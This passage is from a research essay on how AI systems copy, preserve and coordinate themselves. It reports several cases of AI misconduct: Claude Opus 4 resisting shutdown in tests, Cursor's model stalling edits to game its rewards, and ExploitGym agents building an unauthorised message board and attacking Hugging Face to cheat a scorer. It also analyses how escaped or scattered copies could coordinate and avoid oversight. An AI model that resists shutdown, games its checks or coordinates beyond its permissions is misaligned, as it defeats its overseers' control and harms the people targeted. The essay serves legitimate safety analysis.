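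Hinton calls the alternative mortal computation. A computer could use low-power analogue circuits that each differ slightly, and learn to exploit those differences. What it learned would work only on that hardware and would be lost with it. A newer machine could learn to imitate the older one's outputs, but Hinton describes this sort of education as "slow and painful". He drew the same contrast in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, according to CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Brains are also mortal in this sense. Nobody can copy one person's neural connections into another's head, so people have to teach each other.

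Not quite every machine can run a copy, though. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) defines a computation as immortal if it consists entirely of steps from some reference set, such as the instructions that a family of chips supports. A machine can run the program only if it can carry out those steps. An AI model also needs enough memory, software that specifies how to combine the numbers in its weights file, and the table that converts text into tokens.

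Engineers could also design AI systems that are not immortal. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that human-level AI may need "mortal" hardware, meaning that what a system has learned is lost when its hardware fails. If so, the most capable systems would lack the immortality that worries Hinton. This is speculative, and today's leading models all run on digital chips.

### Weights, running copies, memories and aims

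Hinton's argument is about the weights. A system's running copies, memories and aims might also survive or disappear, and some might survive when others don't.

Weights are the easiest part of a system to keep, though stored weights do nothing until someone runs them. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this ties the models' survival to that of one company.

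Developers routinely stop running their models. Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for new ones because the cost of serving customers rises roughly in line with the number of models on offer. Even an old model with few users needs its own chips. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use it despite its retirement, but makes no such promise for other models.

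Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. What a copy learns during use is kept only in the text it is working on and any notes it saves, so a copy restored from the weights alone has no record of what earlier copies did or planned. Notes are easy to store, since a million tokens of text take up about 4.5 megabytes, around one thirty-thousandth of a 140-gigabyte weights file. But overseers can read and delete notes much more easily than they can interpret weights, which is a drawback for any system with a secret plan.

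A system's aims are harder to pin down. Every restored copy will share some tendencies from training, but its instructions and notes determine much of what it does at any given time. A hospital and a fraudster can use the same weights on the same day. Aims can also outlast the weights if a system trains or instructs a successor to pursue them, though, as with any successor, it may not keep pursuing them.

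Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between losing copies and losing aims. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, especially if its replacement would not share its values, and sometimes misbehaved to avoid shutdown when it had no other option. The tests were artificial, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. But they suggest that a promise to keep the weights may not satisfy a model whose training has given it a strong preference about what its successor does.

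### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose ten places each hold one copy of a weights file, and each copy has a 10 per cent chance of loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. If somebody replaces the missing copies at the end of every year, the chance of losing the file at any point in the next million years is only about one in 10,000.

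The replacement does most of the work here. Without it, the chance that all ten copies are gone after t years is

(1 − 0.9ᵗ)¹⁰

which passes 50 per cent after about 26 years and reaches 95 per cent after 50. Starting with twenty copies instead of ten would add only about six years to the first figure. Long survival therefore requires an active party, human or AI, that keeps checking the copies and making new ones.

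It also requires the losses to be independent. Let c be the yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy at once. The chance of total loss becomes

c + (1 − c) × 0.1¹⁰

If c is 1 per cent, the file will last about a century on average, and adding ten thousand copies would not noticeably change that.

Librarians and engineers have long had to deal with the risk that a shared cause will make many copies fail together. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, cite a six-month log of every fault among 368 disk drives at Berkeley, in which a single power cut caused 22 per cent of all machine restarts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, a backup site across the river took over as planned, but staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets and it eventually stopped working too. One administrator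 may also have the power to delete every copy, or all the copies may depend on the same outside company. The money can also run out, which Baker and colleagues note harms digital records more than paper ones.

The hardware they discuss is dated, such as CD-ROMs that were sold as lasting up to a century but often failed within five years. Copies can still be lost to a shared cause, though, and security can make this more likely. A developer that wants to prevent theft has reason to keep few copies, encrypt them and limit who can access them. If it then loses the encryption key, all the copies become useless at once.

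A government order can have the same effect on running copies. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported the next day that the company had suspended both models for all customers because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The number and location of running copies made no difference. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the order on 30 June and general access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Anthropic could bring the model back after 19 days because the order hadn't destroyed its weights. Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique that had worried the government, but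 also flags more harmless requests.

Such an order would work much less well on an open-weight model, because thousands of people in many countries may have the file. Their copies are about as independent of one another as copies can be, but they still share every flaw in the model, and a defender who learns how to recognise or disable one running copy probably knows how to do the same to the rest.

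### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

Most of the worry about immortal AI concerns aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (*AGI and Lock-in*, 2022) make the most detailed case that AI could preserve a set of aims for longer than any dynasty has lasted. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the relevant work at least as well as people. Their argument has roughly five premises.

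1. Digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed statement of someone's aims for as long as anyone maintains it.
2. When the statement is unclear, the institution in charge can consult a stored mind that understood it, such as an AI system or a computer simulation of the founder's brain.
3. AI systems can carry out those aims faithfully.
4. The institution can check these systems against backups and against one another, and can replace or reset any that have changed.
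5. If most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution, no outside force will be able to remove it.

On these premises, the institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years and perhaps for trillions, even if they were the aims of a human ruler who died near the beginning. The claim is mainly about feasibility, so a reader can accept it and still think that nobody is likely to build such an institution.

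History supports the argument's premise that death limits how long a ruler's aims last, since a ruler's death has often changed a regime's policies even where the regime survived. Those aims would be more likely to last if the officials who carried them out could not lose interest or die.

The first premise is the most secure. The redundancy calculation shows that storage could last almost indefinitely if someone keeps repairing the copies and nothing destroys them all at once. Avoiding total loss is difficult over such long periods. A 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of total failure below about one in ten million. The ancient empires Arbesman studied lasted 220 years on average, which implies a yearly risk about 43,000 times higher. An institution could reduce its risk by spreading across many sites, perhaps eventually beyond Earth, but it would have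 to avoid political failures as well as physical ones such as fires.

Consulting a stored mind to settle disputes over meaning leaves a lot of power with whoever does the consulting. People's views change, so somebody has to decide whether to restore the ruler as he was at 50 or at 80, and what to tell him about a world he has never seen. Because the mind can be restarted repeatedly from the same state, an official could keep rewording the question until he got the answer he wanted. The institution could give this job to loyal AI systems, but then the second premise depends on the third.

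The third premise requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. No developer can currently guarantee that a system will do so. Lock-in might still occur if alignment fails, because the institution could preserve the wrong aims just as effectively.

A short calculation can confirm that a system's weights file is identical to a backup, but it is much harder to check whether the system will treat a new situation as its founder would have wished. If all the inspectors are copies with the same flaw, they may all approve the same mistake.

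The final premise assumes that an institution already has nearly all the world's power, which is most of what people fear. Such an institution would be dangerous even if it lasted only fifty years. Copying might help somebody get that power, but this argument is only about why the power might never end once they have it.

### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that AI systems could back themselves up and move to new machines, so a ruling ideology could in principle last as long as civilisation does. He thought this lock-in was most likely if one set of values came to dominate the world, because no rivals would remain to dislodge it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he warned that fixing today's best guesses forever could lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

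The economist Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality does not guarantee power or stable values. We can easily imagine immortals competing with one another. Companies, clubs, cities and nations can last a very long time, but their values often change a great deal. People also change their values without dying. Even software, which is immortal in Hinton's sense, "consistently rots". Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument requires one power with stable values to take over everything, and that the only scenario MacAskill offers for this is Bostrom's, in which a single AI system very quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined. Hanson doubts that this will happen.

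Software rot happens mostly because operating systems, chips and file formats change while the stored program stays the same, until it no longer runs or no longer does what people need. Enthusiasts still play arcade games from the 1980s by simulating the old machines on new ones. An AI institution could do the same for an old model, so rot is a weak objection to the claim that a system can survive. It is a much stronger objection to the claim that an unchanged system could stay powerful, because its competitors would improve, though this would matter less to a ruler without competitors.

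Companies and nations are imperfect comparisons, since their values change partly because members leave or die, and backups would remove that cause. The comparison with individual people is harder to dismiss, since people change their minds through learning and argument, and an AI system that learns might do so too. It might notice, for instance, that two of its principles conflict and give one up. Finnveden and colleagues could answer that the institution would reset any system that did this. No human organisation has been able to restore its members to an earlier state, so there is no historical evidence on whether that would work.

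Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face alien competitors in about a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it would be little help to people living under the regime before then.

Hanson's objection therefore shows that lock-in does not follow from immortality. It is weaker against the claim that a power which had already taken over could use copying to keep control. Hanson's practical worry is close to MacAskill's. MacAskill would limit competition between cultures so that humanity has time to reflect before any values become permanent, but Hanson thinks that a central body strong enough to do this could itself cause the lock-in.

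### Exact copies and copies that change

A system should copy itself exactly to preserve its aims, but it has to change to cope with a changing world. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that systems will change, and that the outcome will be bad.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome spread by adding features users wanted, Internet Explorer fell behind, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

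The Price equation, which he cites in support, expresses the idea exactly. Let z be some trait, such as a willingness to break rules, and let w be the number of successors that an individual leaves. A bar marks an average over the population. Then

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term covers changes that occur in copying. If every copy is exact, all individuals have the same z and both terms are zero, so the average does not change and the population does not evolve, even with a million copies.

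If rule-breakers make up 1 per cent of a varied population and each leaves 1.1 successors for every one that a rule-keeper leaves, their share rises to only about 1.1 per cent after one generation, but they are the majority after 49. That would take more than 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, and seven weeks with one generation a day.

Hendrycks expects companies to create the variation by giving their AI agents different goals and constraints. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. In his deliberately speculative story, AI systems later design their own successors, and those least bound by their original programmers improve fastest and drift furthest. He calls agents that spread this way selfish, meaning only that their behaviour spreads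 their own kind at others' expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word even to an AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but less well understood.

The three conditions are plausible for AI, but they do not determine which traits will spread. At present, customers and developers do most of the selecting, so the process resembles dog breeding, which has produced some very friendly animals, more than the evolution of wolves. Hendrycks replies that an AI product can also spread by merely appearing useful, so buyers may reward deception they can't detect. The outcome therefore depends on how well people can inspect what they buy. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

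Hinton suggests more hopefully in his abstract that digital minds should be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve. If Hendrycks is right, the second reason might not hold for long.

A system might avoid the choice between exact copying and change by keeping its weights fixed and adapting through its notes. This happened on a small scale in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, where copies did better when they inherited notes about earlier failures. Those notes were about how to get a model running, and there was no sign that the copies' aims had changed. But over many generations, selection would favour whichever notes helped copies to spread, including any that changed the copies' aims.

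Finnveden and colleagues need a stronger version of this solution, in which an institution keeps updating its knowledge and methods indefinitely while its aims stay fixed. Hanson doubts this would work, because he doubts that a mind's values are separate enough from the rest of it. Present models give his doubt some support, since they have no separate file of aims that a developer could lock while retraining everything else, and training for a new skill can change other behaviour too. Future systems might be designed differently.

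### What each danger requires

Evidence that aims drift makes permanent rule less likely and runaway selection more likely, so the two fears partly compete with each other.

A regime that preserves a dead ruler's aims needs exact copying for centuries. It can survive adapting badly only if it has no serious rivals. AI copies that turn against the company running them also need to share an aim, but perhaps only for a few weeks. Their weights are already identical, so drift is a smaller obstacle for them than for the regime. They would have to act before the company retired the model, or else pass the aim on to its successor.

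Unauthorised copies on other people's devices need to adapt, because defenders will learn to block any method that never changes. Even if their original aims drift, the copies could do a lot of damage, much as an infection can.

Hendrycks's scenario depends on adaptation and competition, and hardly on immortality. Selection happens when less successful designs drop out of use, so retiring models quickly speeds it up.

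An AI system would find it hardest to keep its original aims if it escaped and had to survive for decades among hostile defenders, because it would have to keep changing its methods without changing its aims. Aims could be preserved more easily if AI systems competed first and the winner began making exact copies of itself once it had no rivals left. It would then preserve the aims that had helped it win, which might not be the ones its makers had given it.

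## How copies share what they learn

A self-copying AI system would supposedly escape another human limit, slow communication. Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known defender of this claim, told a conference in May 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Developers do share learning between copies this way, but mainly while they train a model, and the copies that customers use have usually finished training.

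### Averaging the weights

When several copies of a language model train together, they start with identical weights and each receives a different part of the data. Each copy computes how its weights should change to fit the data it has seen. The copies then exchange these changes and all apply the average, which makes them identical again for the next round. If w is the list of weights that every copy has at the start of a round, and wᵢ is the list that copy i has reached by the end of it, then

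Δᵢ = w − wᵢ

w′ = w − η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

Here n is the number of copies, Δᵢ is the change from copy i, w′ is the list of weights that all the copies use next, and η sets how far the weights move. If η is 1, the new weights are the average of the copies' weights. Suppose a weight starts at 2.4 in three copies, and after training it is 2.5 in one, 2.6 in another and still 2.4 in the third. With η at 1, all three copies then continue with 2.5.

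Averaging does less than Hinton's remark suggests when only one copy has learned something. If a thousand copies train and a weight moves from 2.4 to 2.5 in only one of them, the average is 2.4001. Averaging therefore works well for broad skills, such as programming, that every copy improves at slightly during training, but poorly for a single urgent fact, such as a changed password, which a one-line message would convey in full.

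### A trillion bits and a sentence

Hinton often compares how much people and digital copies can share in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while copies with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits by averaging them. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he guessed that people share about 10 bits a second and called digital copies "billions of times better" at sharing information. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the figure is "millions".

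*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that human speech carries about 39 bits a second. The researchers used recordings of ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud, and multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. A syllable carries more information if it is harder to predict from the one before. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), the languages ranged from 5 bits per syllable, equivalent to a choice among 32 options, to 8 bits, equivalent to a choice among 256. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable, such as Spanish, make up for it by talking faster.

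The measured rate of speech is 39 bits a second, about four times Hinton's guess. A 100-gigabit link carries raw data about 2.6 billion times as fast as speech, so the difference between his guess and the measured rate hardly matters. A trillion weights at two bytes each come to 16 trillion bits, which would take a person about 13,000 years to recite.

But an update may be large even when the copy has learned very little. Suppose a copy trains on a million tokens of text, or about 36 million bits. Its update is more than 400,000 times larger than the text. Another copy with the same starting weights and training procedure could compute that update from the text alone, so the update cannot contain more new information than the text does.

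Very small changes to a model's weights can also greatly improve its performance. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a 500-problem maths test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The edit may have brought out an ability the model already had, but sharing the improvement with other copies would still have required sending only the edited weights.

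Copies in training can still share far more than people can, but nobody knows how many times more. The ratio of file size to speech does not measure that difference.

### What averaging requires

Averaging the weights of several copies works only if the copies have the same architecture, meaning the same number of weights in the same arrangement. Each weight in one copy then has a counterpart in the others. The values of those weights must also stay fairly close. Two models trained separately from different random starting points may be equally good, but they store the same skill in different places. Averaging them usually produces a useless model, much as averaging two translations of a novel word by word would produce nonsense. Human brains meet neither condition, so people cannot share what they learn this way.

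The copies also need fast links. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, the sending time is

1.6 × 10¹³ bits / 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

over a 100-gigabit link, and

1.6 × 10¹³ bits / (2 × 10⁷ bits per second) = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9 days

over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second. In ordinary training the copies average after every step, and a step may last only a few seconds, so even 160 seconds would be far too slow. Developers get around this with many fast links working in parallel, which is one reason they put so many chips in the same building.

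### Training across distant sites

Copies can use slower links if they communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each copy takes H training steps on its own data before exchanging anything. This cuts communication by a factor of about H, but the copies' changes combine less well. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which consumer devices train on data that has to stay where it is, often for privacy.

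*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google that also keeps training when hardware fails. The researchers divided the weights into 24 fragments and sent one per step, so each was synchronised every 24 steps. A central program combined whatever had arrived and did not wait for slow or failed groups of chips. With eight groups, a 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for standard training, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

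The advantage was larger when hardware failed often. Douillard and colleagues simulated the failures that a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have if each chip failed once a year, or about one failure every 26 seconds. The eight groups still spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for standard training. The method matched standard training for models of up to 9 billion weights. Those models are small by the standards of leading developers, though the results improved with size.

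*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion weights, trained over the ordinary internet by contributors who could join and leave freely. It reports that the model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in one place. The contributors exchanged heavily compressed updates, a technique set out in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). In an earlier project of this kind, for a model with 10 billion weights, up to 14 participants spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates for every 38 minutes of computing, or about 18 per cent of their time.

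The copies may not even need to match exactly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces full synchronisation with partial mixing that keeps the differences between copies small. It trained about as well as DiLoCo and was less affected by lost connections. So distance is no longer much of an obstacle to averaging weights, at least for sites with enough hardware to train a model.

### What deployed copies exchange

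Developers freeze a leading model's weights when they deploy it, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, so deployed copies mostly exchange text, as people do, though faster and in greater volume. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second is about thirty times as fast as a person talking, but it still needs almost three hours to produce a million tokens, which a 20-megabit home connection can send in about two seconds. Copies have a bigger advantage in reading, because chips can process many tokens of input at once. A copy may take in thousands of tokens a second, compared with about five for a person. But the amount it can work with at one time is limited. According to Transformer, several companies offer models that can handle one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

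Averaging the copies' weights can dilute one copy's discovery. If that copy writes the discovery down instead, a thousand others can read it in full. But what a copy learns by reading helps it only while the text is in its context.

### Learning after deployment

If deployed copies could keep changing their weights, Hinton's description would fit them much better. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. At the start of 2026, researchers disagreed about how soon they would overcome it. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution that year, while Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, said that a much-praised new method from Google was probably just making models "forget a little bit less".

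By December the problem was still common enough for a start-up to sell a remedy. Tech.eu's profile of the company, *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), describes the models that businesses use as needing repeated guidance, as though they were new employees. The profile may stress the problem because the company sells a remedy, but its description matches Transformer's account.

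One exception is Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. It collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its Composer model and turns them into reward signals. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, these signals reflect such things as whether the user kept an edit or sent an annoyed reply. Cursor then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it, in a cycle that takes about five hours. It also updates its Tab model, which suggests what a programmer might type next, several times a day using data from more than 400 million daily requests.

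The deployed copies do pool their experience, on a scale that no group of people could match, but the measured gains were modest. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's results, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also learned bad habits, such as asking unnecessary questions to put off edits that might earn a poor score. Pooled learning gives every copy the same mistakes as well as the same skills, and Cursor has to catch those mistakes in testing before each release.

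Other systems that learn while in use are mostly research projects. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that extracts written lessons from a model's work for users and then trains them into the weights. Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* describes software from Princeton that trains a model on live conversations while it runs on the user's own hardware. If many users did this separately, their copies would become less alike unless someone kept merging them.

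In a November preprint covered by The Rio Times, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model edited its own weights without training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody had independently replicated the result when the article appeared.

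### Who could use each kind of sharing

A developer's own copies have the links, hardware and identical weights that averaging needs. Whoever controls these copies can therefore pool what they learn in a way that no company can with its employees. This is the strongest support for the communication part of Premise 2, and it mainly increases the developer's power.

Copies that wanted to act against their developer would be in a weaker position, because the developer runs the training and decides when to release new weights. They might influence the next version if it learns from their behaviour, but that would be slow and uncertain. To coordinate quickly, they would need text, which the developer can read if it keeps records and has enough time or software to go through them. Speed alone isn't very new, since human conspirators could also send messages quickly once they had the telegraph.

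Learning after deployment would make pre-deployment testing a weaker safeguard, even if the copies never plotted. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that after six months, a model that keeps learning no longer has the weights its developers tested. If the weights are frozen, a developer can test one copy and know that the others start out the same, but if the copies share updates every few hours, the developer has to repeat the tests just as often.

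Unauthorised copies on household devices could hardly average their weights. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with two for running a model. A model with 26 billion weights would therefore need about 416 gigabytes to train, which would take more than a hundred of the television boxes in Anthropic's experiment, even if each had 4 gigabytes to spare. Uploading the weights once at 20 megabits a second would take almost six hours.

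The copies could avoid some of this if one of them controlled a well-equipped machine. That copy could train an adapter and send it to the others. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a model without replacing it. Transformer compares its size to that of a short phone video. A 100-megabyte adapter would take 40 seconds to upload over the same connection. But the copies would then depend on a machine that defenders could find and switch off. They would also need a way to reject harmful updates from impostors. The Covenant project handled this problem by checking every participant's contribution.

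Text is the more realistic option for scattered copies. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, copies inherited notes that were only text, and these raised the success rate considerably. Such messages are small enough to send over almost any connection, so scattered copies can communicate roughly as well as a criminal gang with phones, but they read and write much faster.

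## Whether copies of one system act together

Copies that can exchange messages faster than any group of people still need a reason to help one another. Premise 2 of the argument from copying tends to take that reason for granted, on the ground that copies of one system are all the same system. This runs together having the same weights, wanting the same outcome and managing to act jointly. Copies with identical weights may want different outcomes, and copies that want the same outcome may still fail to bring it about. ("Want" here means only that a system reliably steers towards something.)

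### Two copies and one meeting room

Suppose two managers each have an assistant that runs on the same model, and both managers ask for the only meeting room at ten o'clock. The copies have the same weights and, in a sense, the same aim, which is to get the room for "my manager". But that phrase refers to a different person for each copy, so only one copy can succeed. Philosophers call such aims indexical, because what they refer to depends on who has them.

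The conflict would disappear if both copies aimed to give the room to whoever needed it more. But most instructions people give AI systems are closer to the original request. People tell a copy to finish its own job and don't mention the jobs of other copies.

A shared aim is not enough either. Suppose thirty copies want to finish thirty equally urgent jobs, and each picks one without consulting the others. If they pick at random, the average number of jobs that at least one copy takes on is

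30 × [1 − (29/30)³⁰] ≈ 19

If copies of a system all reason identically and pick the same job, they cover only that job. Similarity makes this problem worse, and people partly avoid it because their tastes and skills differ. Somebody has to give the copies something to tell them apart, such as a number or a list of assignments, but this is easy to do.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma shows why similarity might still help copies act together. Two copies in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own points.

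| One copy's choice | Its points if the other cooperates | Its points if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other copy cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3p points on average, and defecting earns

5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

so defecting is better by 1 + p points, whatever p is. This is how causal decision theory treats the problem. It counts only what a choice brings about, and nothing that happens in one room can change what happens in the other. Both copies reason this way, both defect, and each gets 1 point when it could have had 3.

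Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice indicates. If an exact copy faces the same problem, a decision to cooperate is strong evidence that the other copy will cooperate too. Let q be the probability that both make the same choice. Cooperating now earns 3q, and defecting earns

q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

so cooperating is better whenever q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 99 per cent, cooperating earns 2.97 points and defecting 1.04.

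The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between near-replicas is a version of Newcomb's problem, the standard puzzle that divides causal and evidential decision theory, and he favoured defecting. A few years later Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperating and called his view superrationality. The dispute is still open. Causal theorists grant that copies which cooperate earn more points, but reply that each of them had a cooperative partner and would have earned 5 points by defecting. Evidential theorists answer that nobody ever gets those 5 points against an exact copy.

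Language models pick up their habits of choice from text and training, and nobody installs a decision theory in them. Developers also usually add some randomness to a model's output, and copies rarely face exactly the same situation, so q, the probability that two copies make the same choice, is below 1. Even a very high q would make cooperation profitable but wouldn't guarantee it, because two copies that both defect have also made the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes this happening in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could talk to one another, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

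The dilemma also depends on each copy caring only about its own points. If both want the highest total, cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 when the other cooperates and from 2 to 5 when the other defects, so both theories recommend cooperating. A shared aim therefore does more to make copies act together than a particular decision theory does, and the argument that they would act together depends largely on how they would come to share an aim.

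### Shulman's superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) addresses this question for emulations, or uploaded human minds. It defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, much as worker bees do for their colony.

He expected competition to produce such groups. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. No copy would be tired or bored, so output on short tasks might rise severalfold. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion. Employers could keep adding copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware, so even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for that hardware.

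Shulman suggested keeping the members' aims the same by testing one saved version exhaustively, copying it, and replacing each copy after a short period of work, before its values had time to change. Billions of such copies could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. He thought that they could enforce either a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A superorganism might also take risks in war that no population of individuals would accept. For example, it might launch a first strike that would destroy the enemy even if retaliation would kill 90 per cent of its own members, because it could soon replace the lost copies.

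The paper also addresses indexical aims. Suppose emulation A is about to be succeeded by two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. A's wishes are best served if B and C care equally about each other, so A has a reason to give them that aim in advance. This solves the meeting-room problem, but it requires someone in A's position who can set the copies' aims. At present developers and customers set those aims, and a customer usually wants a copy to care about that customer's own task.

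In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general. Today's language models meet one of his conditions, since each new conversation starts from the same weights, with no memory of other conversations unless somebody supplies notes. Developers did not have to persuade anyone to accept this. The condition holds less well for agents that work for days and accumulate notes.

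In a passage on goal coordination that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom thought it nearly impossible for a large human group to be completely united in purpose, at least until drugs or genetic selection could make people docile. But he defines his "copy clan" as having a common goal, so the passage gives little reason to expect copies to share a goal in practice.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that if one to five companies each run one to three leading models, with a million copies of each, "there's basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. The total could be anywhere from one to fifteen under his assumptions. His main concern was that nobody yet knows how to specify the values those minds would have.

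This seems about right as a description of what training leaves in the copies, but it goes too far as a description of what they do, because a copy's instructions largely determine its aims at any moment. Similarly, lawyers who went to the same school often argue opposite sides of a case. The remark is most relevant to copies that have stopped following their instructions, because their different instructions would no longer divide them, leaving whatever tendencies they share.

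### Hanson's reply

Replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson accepted that shared values help, but thought they help less and have greater drawbacks than Shulman supposed. He wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." He pointed out that in both biology and human organisations, loyalty is strong on small scales, such as a body or a team, and much weaker across a species or a nation.

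Hanson also thought that ordinary contracts and property rights could achieve most of the gains. An emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Constant replacement also has drawbacks, because copies that adapt to different tasks become hard to merge again, and a single version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson granted that workers copied from one intensively trained original would agree with one another more easily. He expected this to make organisations somewhat larger, but saw no reason to expect one that covered the world.

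The comparison with species and nations is the weaker part of this reply, because no nation has been able to restore its citizens to an earlier state. His point about specialists is stronger and already applies to language models. An agent that has kept notes on one project for a month is more useful on that project than a fresh copy, but it is also less like the other copies. The operator can erase these differences only by deleting what the copies have learned.

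### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of copies organised itself, against its developer's intentions. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's developers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the way the instructions required. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. Some of them noticed signs of other agents, and on 8 July one set up an unauthorised message board.

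Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents wanted to pass the test. They believed an automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool it. METR used AI systems to classify the motives in the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Each agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five were acting on an assignment from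 another agent or a division of labour, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers.

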